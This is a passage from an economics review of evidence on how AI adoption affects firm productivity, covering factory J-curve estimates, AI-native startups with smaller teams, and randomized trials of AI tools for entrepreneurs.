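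McElheran and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Random errors in measuring AI use pull simple estimates towards zero, and the instrument leaves out the plants that gain most from AI. Measurement error alone could not explain a ratio of 44, because noise would have to make up about 98% of the variation in the AI index that remains after the controls. They also cite an experiment in Indian manufacturing, in which better management raised TFP by about 60%, to show that effects this large are possible.

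McElheran and colleagues have become more cautious about their causal claims. In the abstract of the first version, a 2025 Census working paper, they reported "causal evidence" of the J-curve. In the December 2025 version, they write that they do not aim for definitive causal estimates from the instrument, although their conclusion still describes AI as causing the losses. The losses of 1–2% are a better guide to a typical manufacturer than the 44% figure, which is best read as a sign that some plants may have lost far more, not as a measure of how much.

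### Older firms lose more

The evidence on age does not rest on the instrument alone. When McElheran and colleagues compared firms with their own past, they also let the effect of AI vary with firm age:

effect on log value added = 0.0790 − 0.0307 × ln(firm age)

The effect is positive for young firms and falls to zero at about age 13. The researchers estimated similar equations for growth in 2017–2021. The table shows the results of all three equations for firms of different ages.

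| Firm age | Value added, 2012–2017 | Sales growth, 2017–2021 | Growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0.0% | +1.0% | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2% | 0.0% |

Young firms gain early and keep growing faster, while firms aged 50 lose early and do not recover by 2021. McElheran and colleagues estimate the extra productivity growth of young plants at roughly 2% over four years, which matches the equation's result for a one-year-old firm. But the 2012–2017 comparison needs a firm's records from both years, so it excludes all firms founded after 2012, including AI-native ones. Its results for the very youngest firms are extrapolations.

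The instrumented estimates are more extreme at plant level. McElheran and colleagues count a plant as old from the age of 25. Among old plants, one standard deviation more AI use goes with a TFP loss of about 68%, while among younger plants the effect is close to zero. However, the margin of error for younger plants runs from a loss of a third of TFP to a gain of three-quarters. The instrument is also weaker for old plants, with an F statistic just below 10 when they are estimated separately.

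To explain the loss, the researchers looked at structured management practices, such as setting production targets and regularly reviewing performance figures. At old plants, one standard deviation more AI use reduced the score for these practices by 0.83 standard deviations. The clearest declines were in reviews of performance figures by ordinary workers and in workers' awareness of production targets, practices through which a plant uses what its workers know.

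Drawing on other research on management, McElheran and colleagues calculate that a drop of this size would by itself cut TFP by 29–32%. They compare this with the total loss of 68% and conclude that the abandoned practices explain roughly half of it. The share depends on the method of calculation, because percentage losses compound. A 32% loss followed by a 53% loss leaves the same output as a single 68% loss. On the logarithmic scale, where losses can be added, the practices explain about a third (0.40 of 1.13). Both calculations rely on the instrument for the size of the drop.

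### Is the cause age, or something that comes with age?

Firm age can distort a comparison of adopters with other firms even when it has no influence on the effect of AI. Suppose that AI has no effect at all, and that 100 young firms grow by 6% a year while 100 old ones grow by 2%. If 50 of the young firms adopt AI but only 10 of the old ones do, adopters grow by 5.3% on average and the other firms by 3.4%. The gap of 1.9 percentage points is due entirely to age, and it disappears when researchers compare firms of the same age.

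If AI does affect young and old firms differently, no single effect is correct for all firms, and adjusting for age won't produce one. Suppose AI adds 3 points of growth at young firms and removes 2 at old ones. The average effect is +2.2 points if 50 of the 60 adopters are young, and −1.2 points if only 10 are. Two sound studies can therefore reach opposite results because their samples differ in age. The firms in the 2012–2017 data were 25 years old on average, and their average loss of 1.9% is almost exactly what the equation predicts for a firm of that age.

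It is harder to show that age itself makes the difference. Older firms also tend to be larger, to own more plants and to have older equipment. This is partly because of how age is defined, since a firm's age in the Census data is the age of its oldest plant. A company with twenty plants counts as old if just one of them is old, and a young company that buys a factory from 1970 is then classed as an old firm.

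McElheran and colleagues adjust for size and the value of equipment, and in the plant data for whether the plant belongs to a larger firm. This removes the direct effects of these traits on productivity. However, the estimates they report allow the effect of AI to vary with age but not with these traits. Suppose AI disrupts production only at plants whose machines are too old to connect to it. Old plants have more such machines, so AI would appear to harm old plants, though it would harm a new plant with second-hand machines just as much. The value of a plant's equipment does not measure the equipment's age or whether it can supply data.

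Young firms may also do better with AI because more of them are trying to expand. A firm one standard deviation above average in pursuing growth through new products and new markets lost about 1% of value added from AI, compared with 2.5% for a firm at the average.

In companies with several plants, McElheran and colleagues find about 40% higher labor productivity at plants that don't use AI when the company's other plants do. If that is right, the plant that installs AI loses productivity while the others gain, so comparing plants exaggerates the company's loss. The estimate uses a version of the same instrument, so the same doubts apply.

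The findings on management practices are the best argument that age itself matters, because they suggest how it does. They would be more convincing if the researchers had also shown the same pattern without the instrument.

### Early and late adopters

The date of adoption may matter as well as the firm's age. If the J-curve is right, early adopters should eventually be ahead, because they have had longer to recover. But a firm that waits can buy a more mature technology and may avoid much of the dip.

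Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, examined more than 3,000 Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022. They measured how far AI had entered each technical field by counting how often the field and AI appeared on the same patent. Machine-tool parts, for example, rose from the second-lowest tenth of fields to the highest in six years. A firm's AI readiness is the average score, from 0 to 1, of the fields in which it files patents. They measured a firm's investment in AI by combining mentions of AI in its annual reports, its AI-related assets and the share of its job advertisements asking for AI skills.

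In fields with low readiness, firms that increased their AI investment had lower revenue per employee the following year. The loss shrank as readiness rose. When Zeng and colleagues allowed readiness to change only through progress in the field as a whole, the loss disappeared at a readiness score of about 0.94, while the average firm scored 0.48. The estimated effect on TFP was slightly negative even at a score of 1. In these data, high readiness therefore mostly prevents losses and rarely produces gains.

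The researchers then split the firms by when they adopted AI. They counted firms that had advertised for AI staff in 2016 or 2017 as early adopters and all others as late. The estimated effect of readiness on the return on AI was 0.106 in the late group and 0.013 in the early group, and only the late group's estimate was statistically significant. Zeng and colleagues conclude that firms that adopt too soon miss the benefits of readiness, and they advise firms in unprepared fields to wait.

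The comparison is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two estimates is 0.093 with a standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be due to chance. At average readiness, the two groups lose about equally from AI investment. The late group includes firms that may never have adopted AI. Because the sample consists of listed companies that file patents, it has few young firms of the kind that do well in the American data.

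A third possibility is that later adopters gain less because the firms with the most to gain adopted first. *AI readiness* and this selection can operate at once, and a simple comparison of early and late adopters cannot separate them. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum proposes one test for whether gains level off with time since adoption and another for whether later adopters gain less. So far he has run the tests only on simulated firms.

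### Does the result carry over to generative AI?

The American plants answered the survey about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Their AI consisted of machine vision, self-driving vehicles inside the factory, AI-equipped robots, and software for tasks such as maintenance and sales forecasting. Installing such systems can mean rebuilding a production line. Because a chatbot requires no such rebuilding, adopting one would avoid much of the physical disruption behind the dip. McElheran and colleagues expect early losses to shrink as the technology matures, and note that their results cover only American manufacturing.

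Other parts of the argument could still apply. If a company lets an AI system write its reports, employees may stop learning what the reports used to teach them, just as factory workers stopped reviewing performance figures. Staff also spend paid hours learning to use the tools and redesigning their work around them, which is a hidden investment. Older companies would again have more routines to replace.

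The surveys of executives described in the previous section do not suggest a deep dip. Most managers reported no effect of AI on sales per employee, and a loss close to 44% would have been hard to miss. Managers could easily overlook a loss of 1–2%, though, which is the size the simpler comparisons found in manufacturing.

A better test would follow firms for years after they adopt generative AI, but suitable comparison firms are becoming scarce. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites figures showing that the share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1% to 19.2% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. Agyekum treats generative AI as a technology with no untreated group at all, since every firm has some work that the technology can do. He therefore proposes to compare firms by how much of their payroll went to such work before ChatGPT.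 Too little time has also passed since firms adopted generative AI. The American study found faster growth over the four years after 2017, and firms that adopted generative AI in 2024 will not have four years of data until 2028.

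## The view that the effect lies in newly founded firms

Supporters of this view see no need to wait until 2028. Founders decide how many people to hire based on what they expect technology to do for them, so AI should change new firms before it changes old ones. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) makes this argument and adds that established firms usually adopt new technology more slowly.

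New firms are also largely missing from the studies described so far, because a firm built around AI has no earlier record for comparison. Suppose workers at an industry's established firms produce $200,000 each, with or without AI. New firms that produce $400,000 per worker take over a tenth of the industry's jobs. Output per worker across the industry rises by 10%, to $220,000, but even a perfect study of the established firms would find no effect.

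New firms could be that much more productive because of what they sell. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, distinguish a process channel, in which employees use AI tools to do their work, from a product channel, in which the AI is part of what the customer buys. *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, Buteau's summary of their paper, gives the example of Gamma, which sells software for making presentations. A design agency needs designers for every order, even if they work faster with AI. Gamma's customers type a request and the software makes the slides, so about 30 employees can serve millions of users.

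### Smaller teams at AI-native startups

Kim and Koning studied startups that took part between winter 2020 and fall 2024 in Y Combinator, a US program that funds and advises young companies in batches. According to Buteau, they counted 990 of the 2,891 startups as AI-native because these had tagged themselves as AI companies. The researchers took January 2025 staff numbers from Revelio Labs, which compiles online career profiles, and found records for 77% of the startups.

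The second sample consists of US startups that closed their first venture financing between 2020 and 2024. These startups had no tags, so the researchers trained a classifier to estimate from each company's description how likely it was to be an AI company. When comparing an AI startup with a non-AI startup, the classifier scored the AI startup higher about 81% of the time.

HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that AI startups in the Y Combinator sample averaged about 13 workers and non-AI startups 42. Most of this 69% gap probably comes from differences in age and industry, since AI startups are more common in recent batches, which have had less time to hire. When Kim and Koning compared startups in the same industry and batch, AI-native ones were 25% smaller. In the second sample they were 12% smaller.

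AI-native startups also had a 13% higher share of engineers than other startups, shares of entry-level workers and managers that were each about 15% lower, and half a level less hierarchy. Their valuations were similar. A company with 25% fewer employees and the same valuation is worth a third more per employee.

The evidence on the two channels favors the product channel. HCAMag reports that AI-native startups named tools such as GitHub Copilot in job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other startups, but that naming them did not predict a smaller team. Startups that built AI into their product had about ten fewer employees than comparable ones. In service industries such as health care and media, AI-native firms had about 30% of the usual headcount.

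Job advertisements are a weak measure of tool use, because a startup can give every programmer Copilot without mentioning it in one. The service-industry figure may also compare different kinds of business. A company that sells tutoring software and a company that employs tutors both count as education companies, but the software company would have had fewer staff even before generative AI.

Kim and Koning compare startups that entered the program together and were measured on the same date, which removes most differences in age, founding cohort and calendar year. But founders choose whether to build an AI company, so the comparison assumes that, within an industry and batch, those who chose AI would otherwise have hired as many people as the rest. That assumption may not hold, because AI-native startups cluster in Silicon Valley, and Burleigh (2026), in *Tech used to be a mecca for young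 talent*, quotes the paper's finding that their employees more often have advanced degrees and come from prestigious employers. Such people might build small teams with any technology. Kim and Koning call their results correlational.

### Why founding year and calendar year are hard to separate

One way around the founders' choice is to compare all firms founded before generative AI with all firms founded after it. This runs into a piece of arithmetic:

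founding year = calendar year − firm age

Firms founded in 2021 and observed in 2022 are the same age as firms founded in 2024 and observed in 2025. The later group could use better AI from the start, but it also faced different interest rates and a different market for venture funding.

More data of the same kind does not help, because two different explanations can predict the same firm sizes. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI lets founders manage with less, so each later founding cohort starts with one worker fewer, and every firm then adds two workers a year. The sizes would be the same if AI had no effect and two other things were true. Firms would add three workers a year if interest rates were stable, but rising rates make every firm, including new ones, one worker smaller with each calendar year.

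| Founded | Observed in | Firm age | Workers if AI shrinks each new cohort | Workers if interest rates shrink every firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2021 | 2023 | 2 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 1 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 2024 | 2026 | 2 | 10 − 3 + 2 = 9 | 10 + 3 − 4 = 9 |

The explanations make the same predictions for every firm in every year, so researchers need a further assumption to choose between them. A sudden break is easier to interpret than a steady trend. If teams shrank only at firms founded from 2023 onward while older firms grew as before, AI would be a more likely cause. But a shortage of venture money could produce the same break, because it mainly affects startups raising their first round.

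Company reports often fail to separate the effect of AI from the effect of founding cohort. Amazon's *AWS Global Startup Trends Report Reveals AI-Native Startups Are Reaching Billion-Dollar Valuations* defines AI-native startups as companies under five years old with AI at the core of their products. It reports that they reach a billion-dollar valuation in 3.5 years, half the time it took before generative AI. Because the definition includes only recently founded companies, the comparison mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed. The age limit also excludes any company that took more than five years to reach that valuation.

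Bowen (2026), in *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, makes a more careful comparison using payroll records from Gusto, which has more than 500,000 small and medium-sized business customers. In the information sector and in professional services, firms founded in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees after twelve months than firms founded in 2023. The difference was about 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 10% in other large technology hubs. There was no significant difference in other industries.

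Bowen, an economist at Gusto, assumes that financing conditions favored the 2024 firms, because interest rates peaked in August 2023 and began to fall in late 2024. On that assumption, the 2024 firms should have hired more, and 6% is a lower bound for the effect of AI. But a firm founded in January 2024 spent most of its first year with rates near their peak, while a firm founded in January 2023 had seven months before rates peaked.

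The comparison with other industries is better evidence, since interest rates affect those industries too. It assumes that no other change affected technology and professional firms more than, say, restaurants. Venture funding probably violates this assumption, because it is concentrated in the technology hubs where team sizes fell most. Bowen acknowledges that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

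### Startups with more and less exposure to AI

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, deal with both problems by measuring exposure to AI before firms could choose whether to adopt it. They followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They used the jobs each startup's staff held in the fall of 2022, just before ChatGPT, to estimate the share of its tasks that generative AI could take over. The median was 41%, and most startups were between 25% and 50%.

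They then compared headcount before and after ChatGPT's release, adjusting for anything that affected all startups founded in the same year in a given quarter, and likewise for each industry and state. An interest rate rise that affected all startups founded in 2020 equally therefore doesn't distort the comparison. The method still assumes that headcount at more exposed and less exposed startups would have followed parallel trends without the release, and the two groups did move together in the five quarters before it.

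Afterwards, headcount fell by 7.5% at a startup whose tasks were all exposed, compared with one with no exposure. Few if any startups were close to full exposure, and the fall at the median startup was 3.1%. The difference between startups with 25% and 50% exposure was only about 2%. The fall came from more people leaving rather than from less hiring. At full exposure, it was 19% where a founder had a computer science degree and about 5% elsewhere.

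The gap opened within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly fast given that Bowen cites a figure of only 23% for small businesses' use of generative AI in 2023. Interest rates were still rising in early 2023, and a startup short of money may first cut staff in marketing or junior programming, who also rank high on exposure. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by excluding every startup that had already raised venture capital and, separately, technology industries. The result held both times, which makes a pure funding explanation less likely, although startups without venture capital can run short of money too.

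The researchers also looked at what the smaller teams produced. At full exposure, contributions to a startup's code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software, rose by 64%. But AI makes code easier to write, so more code doesn't necessarily mean more value. Sales are more informative, though the researchers could match only 45% of the startups to sales records. A fully exposed startup became about 20% more likely to be in the top fifth for sales per employee.

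In a wider sample of 464,877 US firms of all ages, the effect on headcount was strongest among the youngest. Full exposure was associated with 12% fewer staff at large firms up to five years old, and about 3% fewer at large firms over 25. Firms aged 6 to 25 showed no clear effect. This fits the view that young firms reorganize more readily. However, the startups in the main sample all existed before ChatGPT, so they had to reorganize around generative AI, as older companies do. The main sample therefore cannot show whether firms designed around it from the start do better.

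### More new firms, with fewer people in each

Bena and colleagues studied firms founded after ChatGPT appeared. They measured each industry's exposure to AI from its mix of jobs and how often people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for each kind of task in December 2024. They compared industries with above-median and below-median exposure over 2020–2024. After the release of generative AI, the number of new firms rose by 20% more in the above-median group.

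The effect is much smaller in official data. Monthly applications for the tax number that US employers need rose by 3.8% more in exposed sectors. The 20% comes from a commercial database that counts new firms each year in narrow industries, while the 3.8% covers about 20 broad sectors and includes many applications that never lead to a firm with employees. Both figures are differences between two groups of industries, not growth in the total number of startups.

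This design also assumes parallel trends, which is doubtful here because the most exposed industries, in software and information technology, depend heavily on venture capital. Scarcer funding after 2022 probably held back new software companies, so the estimated effect on entry may be too low. The same shortage would also make new teams smaller, so part of the fall in team size may not be due to AI. To check a different threat, recovery from the pandemic, the researchers let industries with many closures in 2020–2021 follow their own trends, and the estimates did not change.

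Exposure is measured as of December 2024, so an industry could also score high because many AI startups had already appeared in it and used Claude heavily. This concern is limited, since the measure ranks industries much as other exposure measures do, with rank correlations of 0.7 and 0.8.

Bena and colleagues searched for evidence on individual companies to see which startups were behind the increase. They call a startup AI-native if its product depends on generative AI, and AI-enabled if it uses generative AI in its own operations. A startup can be both. Among startups founded in 2023 or later with enough information on their websites, 42.8% were AI-native. The table shows the average number of employees at the end of the founding year.

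| Type of startup | Founded before 2022 | Founded after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-native | 4.69 | 3.87 |
| AI-enabled | 7.56 | 5.35 |
| Not known to be AI-enabled | 4–5 | 4–5 |

AI-enabled startups shrank the most, but the recent ones were still larger than startups without known AI use. Selection bias may explain this difference. The researchers counted a startup as AI-enabled only if they found public evidence of AI use, often from company blogs (36%) or job advertisements (25%), and startups with more staff are more likely to publish either.

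In the full startup sample, new companies in exposed categories started with nearly 25% fewer employees than they would have had if they had followed the trend elsewhere. If that held for all new firms, 20% more firms would mean 10% fewer jobs (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). But in official employment data, jobs at firms up to one year old rose by 7.4% more in exposed industries. With 20% more firms, this implies that the average new firm was only about 10% smaller (1.074 / 1.20 ≈ 0.90). Starting size therefore probably fell much more among the startups in the sample than among ordinary new businesses.

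Gupta and colleagues find a similar pattern with smaller effects. Markets with above-median exposure had 6% more new startups, and the average new startup was 7% smaller. Total startup employment, including older startups that cut staff, was about 0.5% lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### What investors pay for

Kim and Koning's claim that AI-native firms create more value per employee rests on valuations, which reflect what investors expect. In their second sample, AI startups had 76% higher valuations per employee, according to HCAMag. A 12% smaller team accounts for only about 14 points of that, which implies that investors valued the companies themselves about 55% higher. This could reflect better prospects or enthusiasm for AI. Teo (2026), in *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, cites $144.9 billion of US venture investment in the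 second quarter of 2026, with AI companies accounting for a substantial share of the largest deals.

If investors pay extra for AI, founders have a reason to use the label. Companies choose the Y Combinator tag themselves and can add it long after they are founded. The AI section of the Y Combinator (2026) directory includes Podium, a company from the 2016 batch with 1,000 employees. Kim and Koning's sample starts in 2020, but a startup from that year could have become an AI company in 2023.

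Headcount is less vulnerable to this objection than valuation, because investors' enthusiasm does not directly reduce it. If anything, extra money should allow a startup to hire more people. If ordinary startups adopted the AI label for marketing, the AI group would look more like the rest, so the true gap in team size would be larger than 25%. The evidence for smaller teams is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for higher output per worker. The most direct evidence on output is the sales data of Gupta and colleagues, which come from startups founded before ChatGPT.

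### How far the pattern extends

Venture-backed startups are a narrow sample, since few new businesses seek venture capital and those that do are unusually technical and plan to grow fast. The fall in team size is smaller in broader samples: 25% at Y Combinator, 12% among venture-backed startups generally, and 6% among Gusto's customers in two sectors. Bowen finds no meaningful change outside the technology hubs.

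*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a still broader sample, from China. It compares company registrations in small areas with stronger and weaker AI skills before and after ChatGPT's release. Founding executive teams, which averaged about two people, shrank by 0.8% more in the areas with stronger skills, a difference of one executive for every 62 new firms. The count leaves out ordinary employees, so it isn't directly comparable with the American figures, but it shows no dramatic change.

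Bena and colleagues found that the increase in new firms was larger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the states with the most venture capital, and in counties with few workers specialized in the new firm's industry. So the evidence that AI helps people start firms covers a wider range of places than the evidence that it makes firms much leaner.

Many of the additional founders may not be building lasting companies. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, analyzed more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new products and users rank them. (Hyunso Kim is not the Hyunjin Kim who wrote with Koning.) Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and solo founders accounted for most of the increase. They engaged less with their products after launch, and teams still held a larger share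 of the top ranks.

Bena and colleagues reply that founders in exposed industries had earned no less in their previous jobs than founders elsewhere, and that they came more often from fast-growing employers but no more often from shrinking ones. This suggests that they started firms because they saw an opportunity rather than because they were laid off. The evidence covers only the roughly one third of startups whose founders the researchers could match to a LinkedIn profile. *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* also found more new firms in exposed US industries and no change in the rate of firm closures, but its data end in the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

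The effect could still lie in newly founded firms even if most of them fail, since a few very successful ones could raise an industry's productivity. The Product Hunt results are stronger evidence against the idea that one person with AI can replace a company than against this view. They don't rule out lean teams, and the average AI startup at Y Combinator still had about 13 people.

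## The view that only random assignment settles the matter

Estimates from observational data can change greatly in size, and even in sign, depending on the method, as they did in the German survey and the American factory data. Researchers who hold this view doubt that better controls will solve the problem, because nobody can list everything that makes a firm choose AI. They would rather assign AI to firms by lottery.

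*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes a milder version of the argument. Field experiments are harder to design, run and fund than laboratory trials, but they show how people use AI in real workflows, over longer periods and with fewer restrictions on the tool.

### What a lottery removes

A randomized trial assigns firms to the treatment or control group by chance, so selection bias is zero on average across all possible assignments. In any single assignment, one group will still be a little stronger by luck.

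A trial in Kenya shows how large this luck can be. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser. Before anyone had used it, average monthly profit was 19,010 shillings in the AI group and 20,097 in the control group. AI can't have caused this gap of about 5%, which is larger than the losses of 1–2% that the simpler comparisons found in American factories.

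Researchers can limit such luck by running a separate lottery within each group of similar firms (stratified randomization) and by adjusting for each firm's earlier results. The luck that remains widens the confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start of a trial. Afterwards some firms ignore their assignment, and others close or stop answering surveys, and the treatment can affect which firms leave. *Learning to Quit?* (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of intensive business training, unrelated to AI, with 553 American startups. Trained startups were more likely to shut down, and did so sooner. Among the survivors, trained startups were more likely to raise outside money, but the two groups of survivors were no longer alike. The training may have helped them, or it may have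 persuaded the weakest founders to quit. Random assignment does not remove this error, though researchers can put limits on it.

### Being offered AI and using it

Researchers can offer AI to randomly chosen firms, but they can rarely force a firm to accept. The effect of being offered AI is therefore a different quantity from the effect of using it.

Suppose a lottery offers an AI system to 100 of 200 firms. In each group of 100, 60 firms are eager and would grow by 6% without AI, and the other 40 would grow by 2%. AI adds 2 percentage points to the growth of firms that use it. All 60 eager firms that are offered the system accept it, and ten eager firms in the control group buy it anyway.

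| Arm | Firms using AI | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| Offered AI | 60 of 100 | 5.6% |
| Not offered AI | 10 of 100 | 4.6% |

The offer raised growth by 1 point and the share of users by 50 percentage points, so the effect of use is 1 / 0.5 = 2 points, which is correct for firms that used AI because of the offer. McElheran and colleagues did the same division with their survey question about expertise. Here chance decides who gets the offer, which removes one of the main doubts about that study. The method still requires that the offer affect growth only through the use of AI.

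Comparing the 60 users in the first arm with the 40 firms that declined would overstate the effect of AI. The users grew by 8% and the others by 2%, and this gap of 6 points is three times the true effect because the eager firms chose to use AI. A government planning to subsidize AI needs to know the effect of the offer, since it can't make firms use what they buy, while a manager deciding whether to use AI cares more about the effect of use.

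### The trial with 515 startups

The startups in *Mapping AI into Production* took part in an online program that the business school INSEAD ran in the fall of 2025. When they entered, 55.3% had customers and about a third had revenue, according to Buteau's summary, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. The lottery placed 255 startups in the treated arm and 260 in the control arm.

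Both arms received credits and tools worth about $25,000 per startup and three hours a week of shared technical training. The workshops that distinguished the arms lasted only one hour a week. One case in the treated arm was FazeShift, which had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers.

Treated startups found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, gives the differences between the arms in both absolute and percentage terms, so readers can estimate each arm's result.

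| Outcome | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Tasks completed | 19 | 21 |
| Startups that won paying customers | 61% | 72% |
| Capital founders wanted to raise | $560,000 | $340,000 |

Treated startups also had 1.9 times the revenue of control startups. Nearly all the extra tasks were internal, such as building the product, while the amount of work with customers and investors did not change.

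Firms in the control arm found six uses for AI on average, so the gains reflect knowing where to use AI rather than having it. Clark nevertheless introduces the result as evidence that startups adopting AI for internal use do better than those that don't.

The researchers also estimated the effect of each additional use by dividing the gain in revenue by the number of extra uses. The result is about 26% more revenue per use, which compounds over 2.7 extra uses to roughly 1.9 times the revenue. This estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by leading founders to more uses, but they probably raised it in other ways too. One of the cases was Ranger, which used AI to win early customers and improve its margins, and later raised money on better terms. A founder who copied Ranger and started selling sooner would have earned more revenue without finding any new use for AI.

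The same case makes the 39.5% fall in demand for capital harder to interpret. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the trial's registered plan, defines capital demand as the investment that founders expect to seek. Founders who had just heard that it is better to raise money later may have lowered their target for that reason, whether or not AI had made their company cheaper to run. The finding that demand for labor did not change rests on a similar measure, the skills founders expected to hire for, and is weak evidence about actual headcount.

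### How firm the revenue result is

The abstract gives no margin of error for the 1.9 estimate. If the result were only just significant at the usual 5% level, its confidence interval would run from no gain to about 3.6 times the control arm's revenue. The $220,000 fall in capital demand is significant at that level, but its interval could likewise be as wide as zero to $440,000.

Startup revenue is also very uneven, so a few companies can determine an arm's average. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, an account of the trial from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from zero to $40,000 of revenue in ten weeks. Suppose each arm had 250 startups that would have earned $2,000 on average, or $500,000 per arm. If one company earned an extra $450,000, its arm would have 1.9 times the revenue of the other.

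Kim and colleagues said in their registered plan that they would limit such outliers by winsorizing at the 90th and 95th percentiles. Winsorizing at the 95th lowers every value above that point to the value there, which affects about 13 startups in an arm of 255. The paper also reports that the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. The estimate at the 90th percentile compares roughly the 25th-best startup in each arm, so one extreme success can't produce it. It is therefore better evidence than the ratio of 1.9 that the gains didn't come from a single lucky startup.

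Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a set of reader's notes written partly with AI, questions an appendix chart in which 48.1% of control startups and 46.6% of treated ones have revenue. Only about a third had revenue at the start, so the chart probably describes a later date. If so, the workshops did not increase the share of startups with revenue, and the whole gain came from startups that earned more. That would fit the large gains at the top, but it is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers.

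Few startups left the trial once it was under way. Buteau's summary puts attrition at 1.6%, balanced across the arms. However, the registered plan counted 585 enrolled startups and described the lottery as already drawn, while the paper analyzes 515, so about 12% seem to have left between the draw and the analysis. Thinking Aides notes that a startup had to file at least one weekly report after the start to count, which would explain why the 1.6% excludes these early departures. The arms are almost equal in size, so similar numbers probably left each one, but the startups that left may have differed between arms. If struggling founders gave up on the AI workshops while successful founders grew bored with the standard ones, the treated arm would look better than it should.

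The trial's registration committed the researchers in advance to three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months after the program. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The working paper is dated March 30, 2026, less than six months after the program ended, so it reported the revenue gain before anyone could know whether the gain had helped startups survive that long.

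A trial of the effect of having AI would need a control group with less access to it. The registered trial *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance* comes closer to this design. It randomly gives teams of founders at a short software-building event either full access to advanced AI agents or limited access to basic ones. Researchers can measure how much each team builds, but the event ends too soon for them to learn whether anyone buys the result.

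### The trial with 640 Kenyan businesses

The Kenyan trial ran in 2023 and did vary access to AI. Business owners in the AI arm could send questions over WhatsApp to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which replied with three to five pieces of practical advice. They also got regular reminders to use it. The control arm got a standard business guide, partly so that owners in both arms would feel they had received help and would answer surveys in the same spirit. Otis and colleagues found that only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

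The outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, measured in standard deviations over the two months after the start.

| Group | Effect of access to the assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

The average effect is indistinguishable from zero. In terms of monthly revenue, the interval runs from about 7% lower to 18% higher, so the trial cannot rule out a modest loss or a substantial gain. With 640 very different businesses, an effect as small as the 1–2% in the factory studies would be very hard to detect.

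The weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, and the stronger ones may have done about 15% better. Otis and colleagues registered this split in advance, so it is more credible than one found by searching the data. After correction for multiple tests, the loss among weaker businesses remains significant (p = 0.02), but the gain among stronger ones does not (p = 0.09). The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a difference between the two halves of a little over 0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.27 in the first draft.

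Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners picked changes that suited their business. One of the stronger owners found another source of power for blackouts, and another began to sell a popular car-wash detergent. This explanation is less certain than the effects themselves, because the owners chose which advice to follow.

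Thinking Aides, the startup trial, found no such divide. Startups that were further along at the start did not gain more than the rest, and the effect on winning customers was larger among startups that had none. The two trials are hard to compare because one gave advice on everyday problems and the other gave examples of companies that had succeeded with AI. Founders who got examples may have needed less judgment to tell good ideas from bad.

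The control group in the Kenyan trial, like the one in the startup trial, included AI users. About 38% of its owners already used ChatGPT every week beforehand. The trial therefore estimated the effect of offering an extra assistant, with reminders, to people who could already use a general one. That effect may be smaller than the effect of using AI rather than never using it, although Otis and colleagues found no clear difference between frequent ChatGPT users and the rest.

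### Experiments inside one online retailer

Large companies can avoid the problem of small samples by randomizing within their own business. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports tests of generative AI in seven parts of an online retailer's operation, including product descriptions and the titles of its Google advertisements. Six of the tests randomly assigned customers to see either the AI version or the usual one, and the advertising test randomly assigned products. The smallest test had 30,000 subjects and the largest 13 million. The effect on sales ranged from none to 16.3%.

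In each test, prices and other inputs stayed the same, so the results are easier to interpret than most firm-level figures. If a firm sells more at the same prices with the same inputs, its TFP has risen. The calculation leaves out the cost of building and running the AI system. It also can't show what happens to jobs, because the design holds labor fixed.

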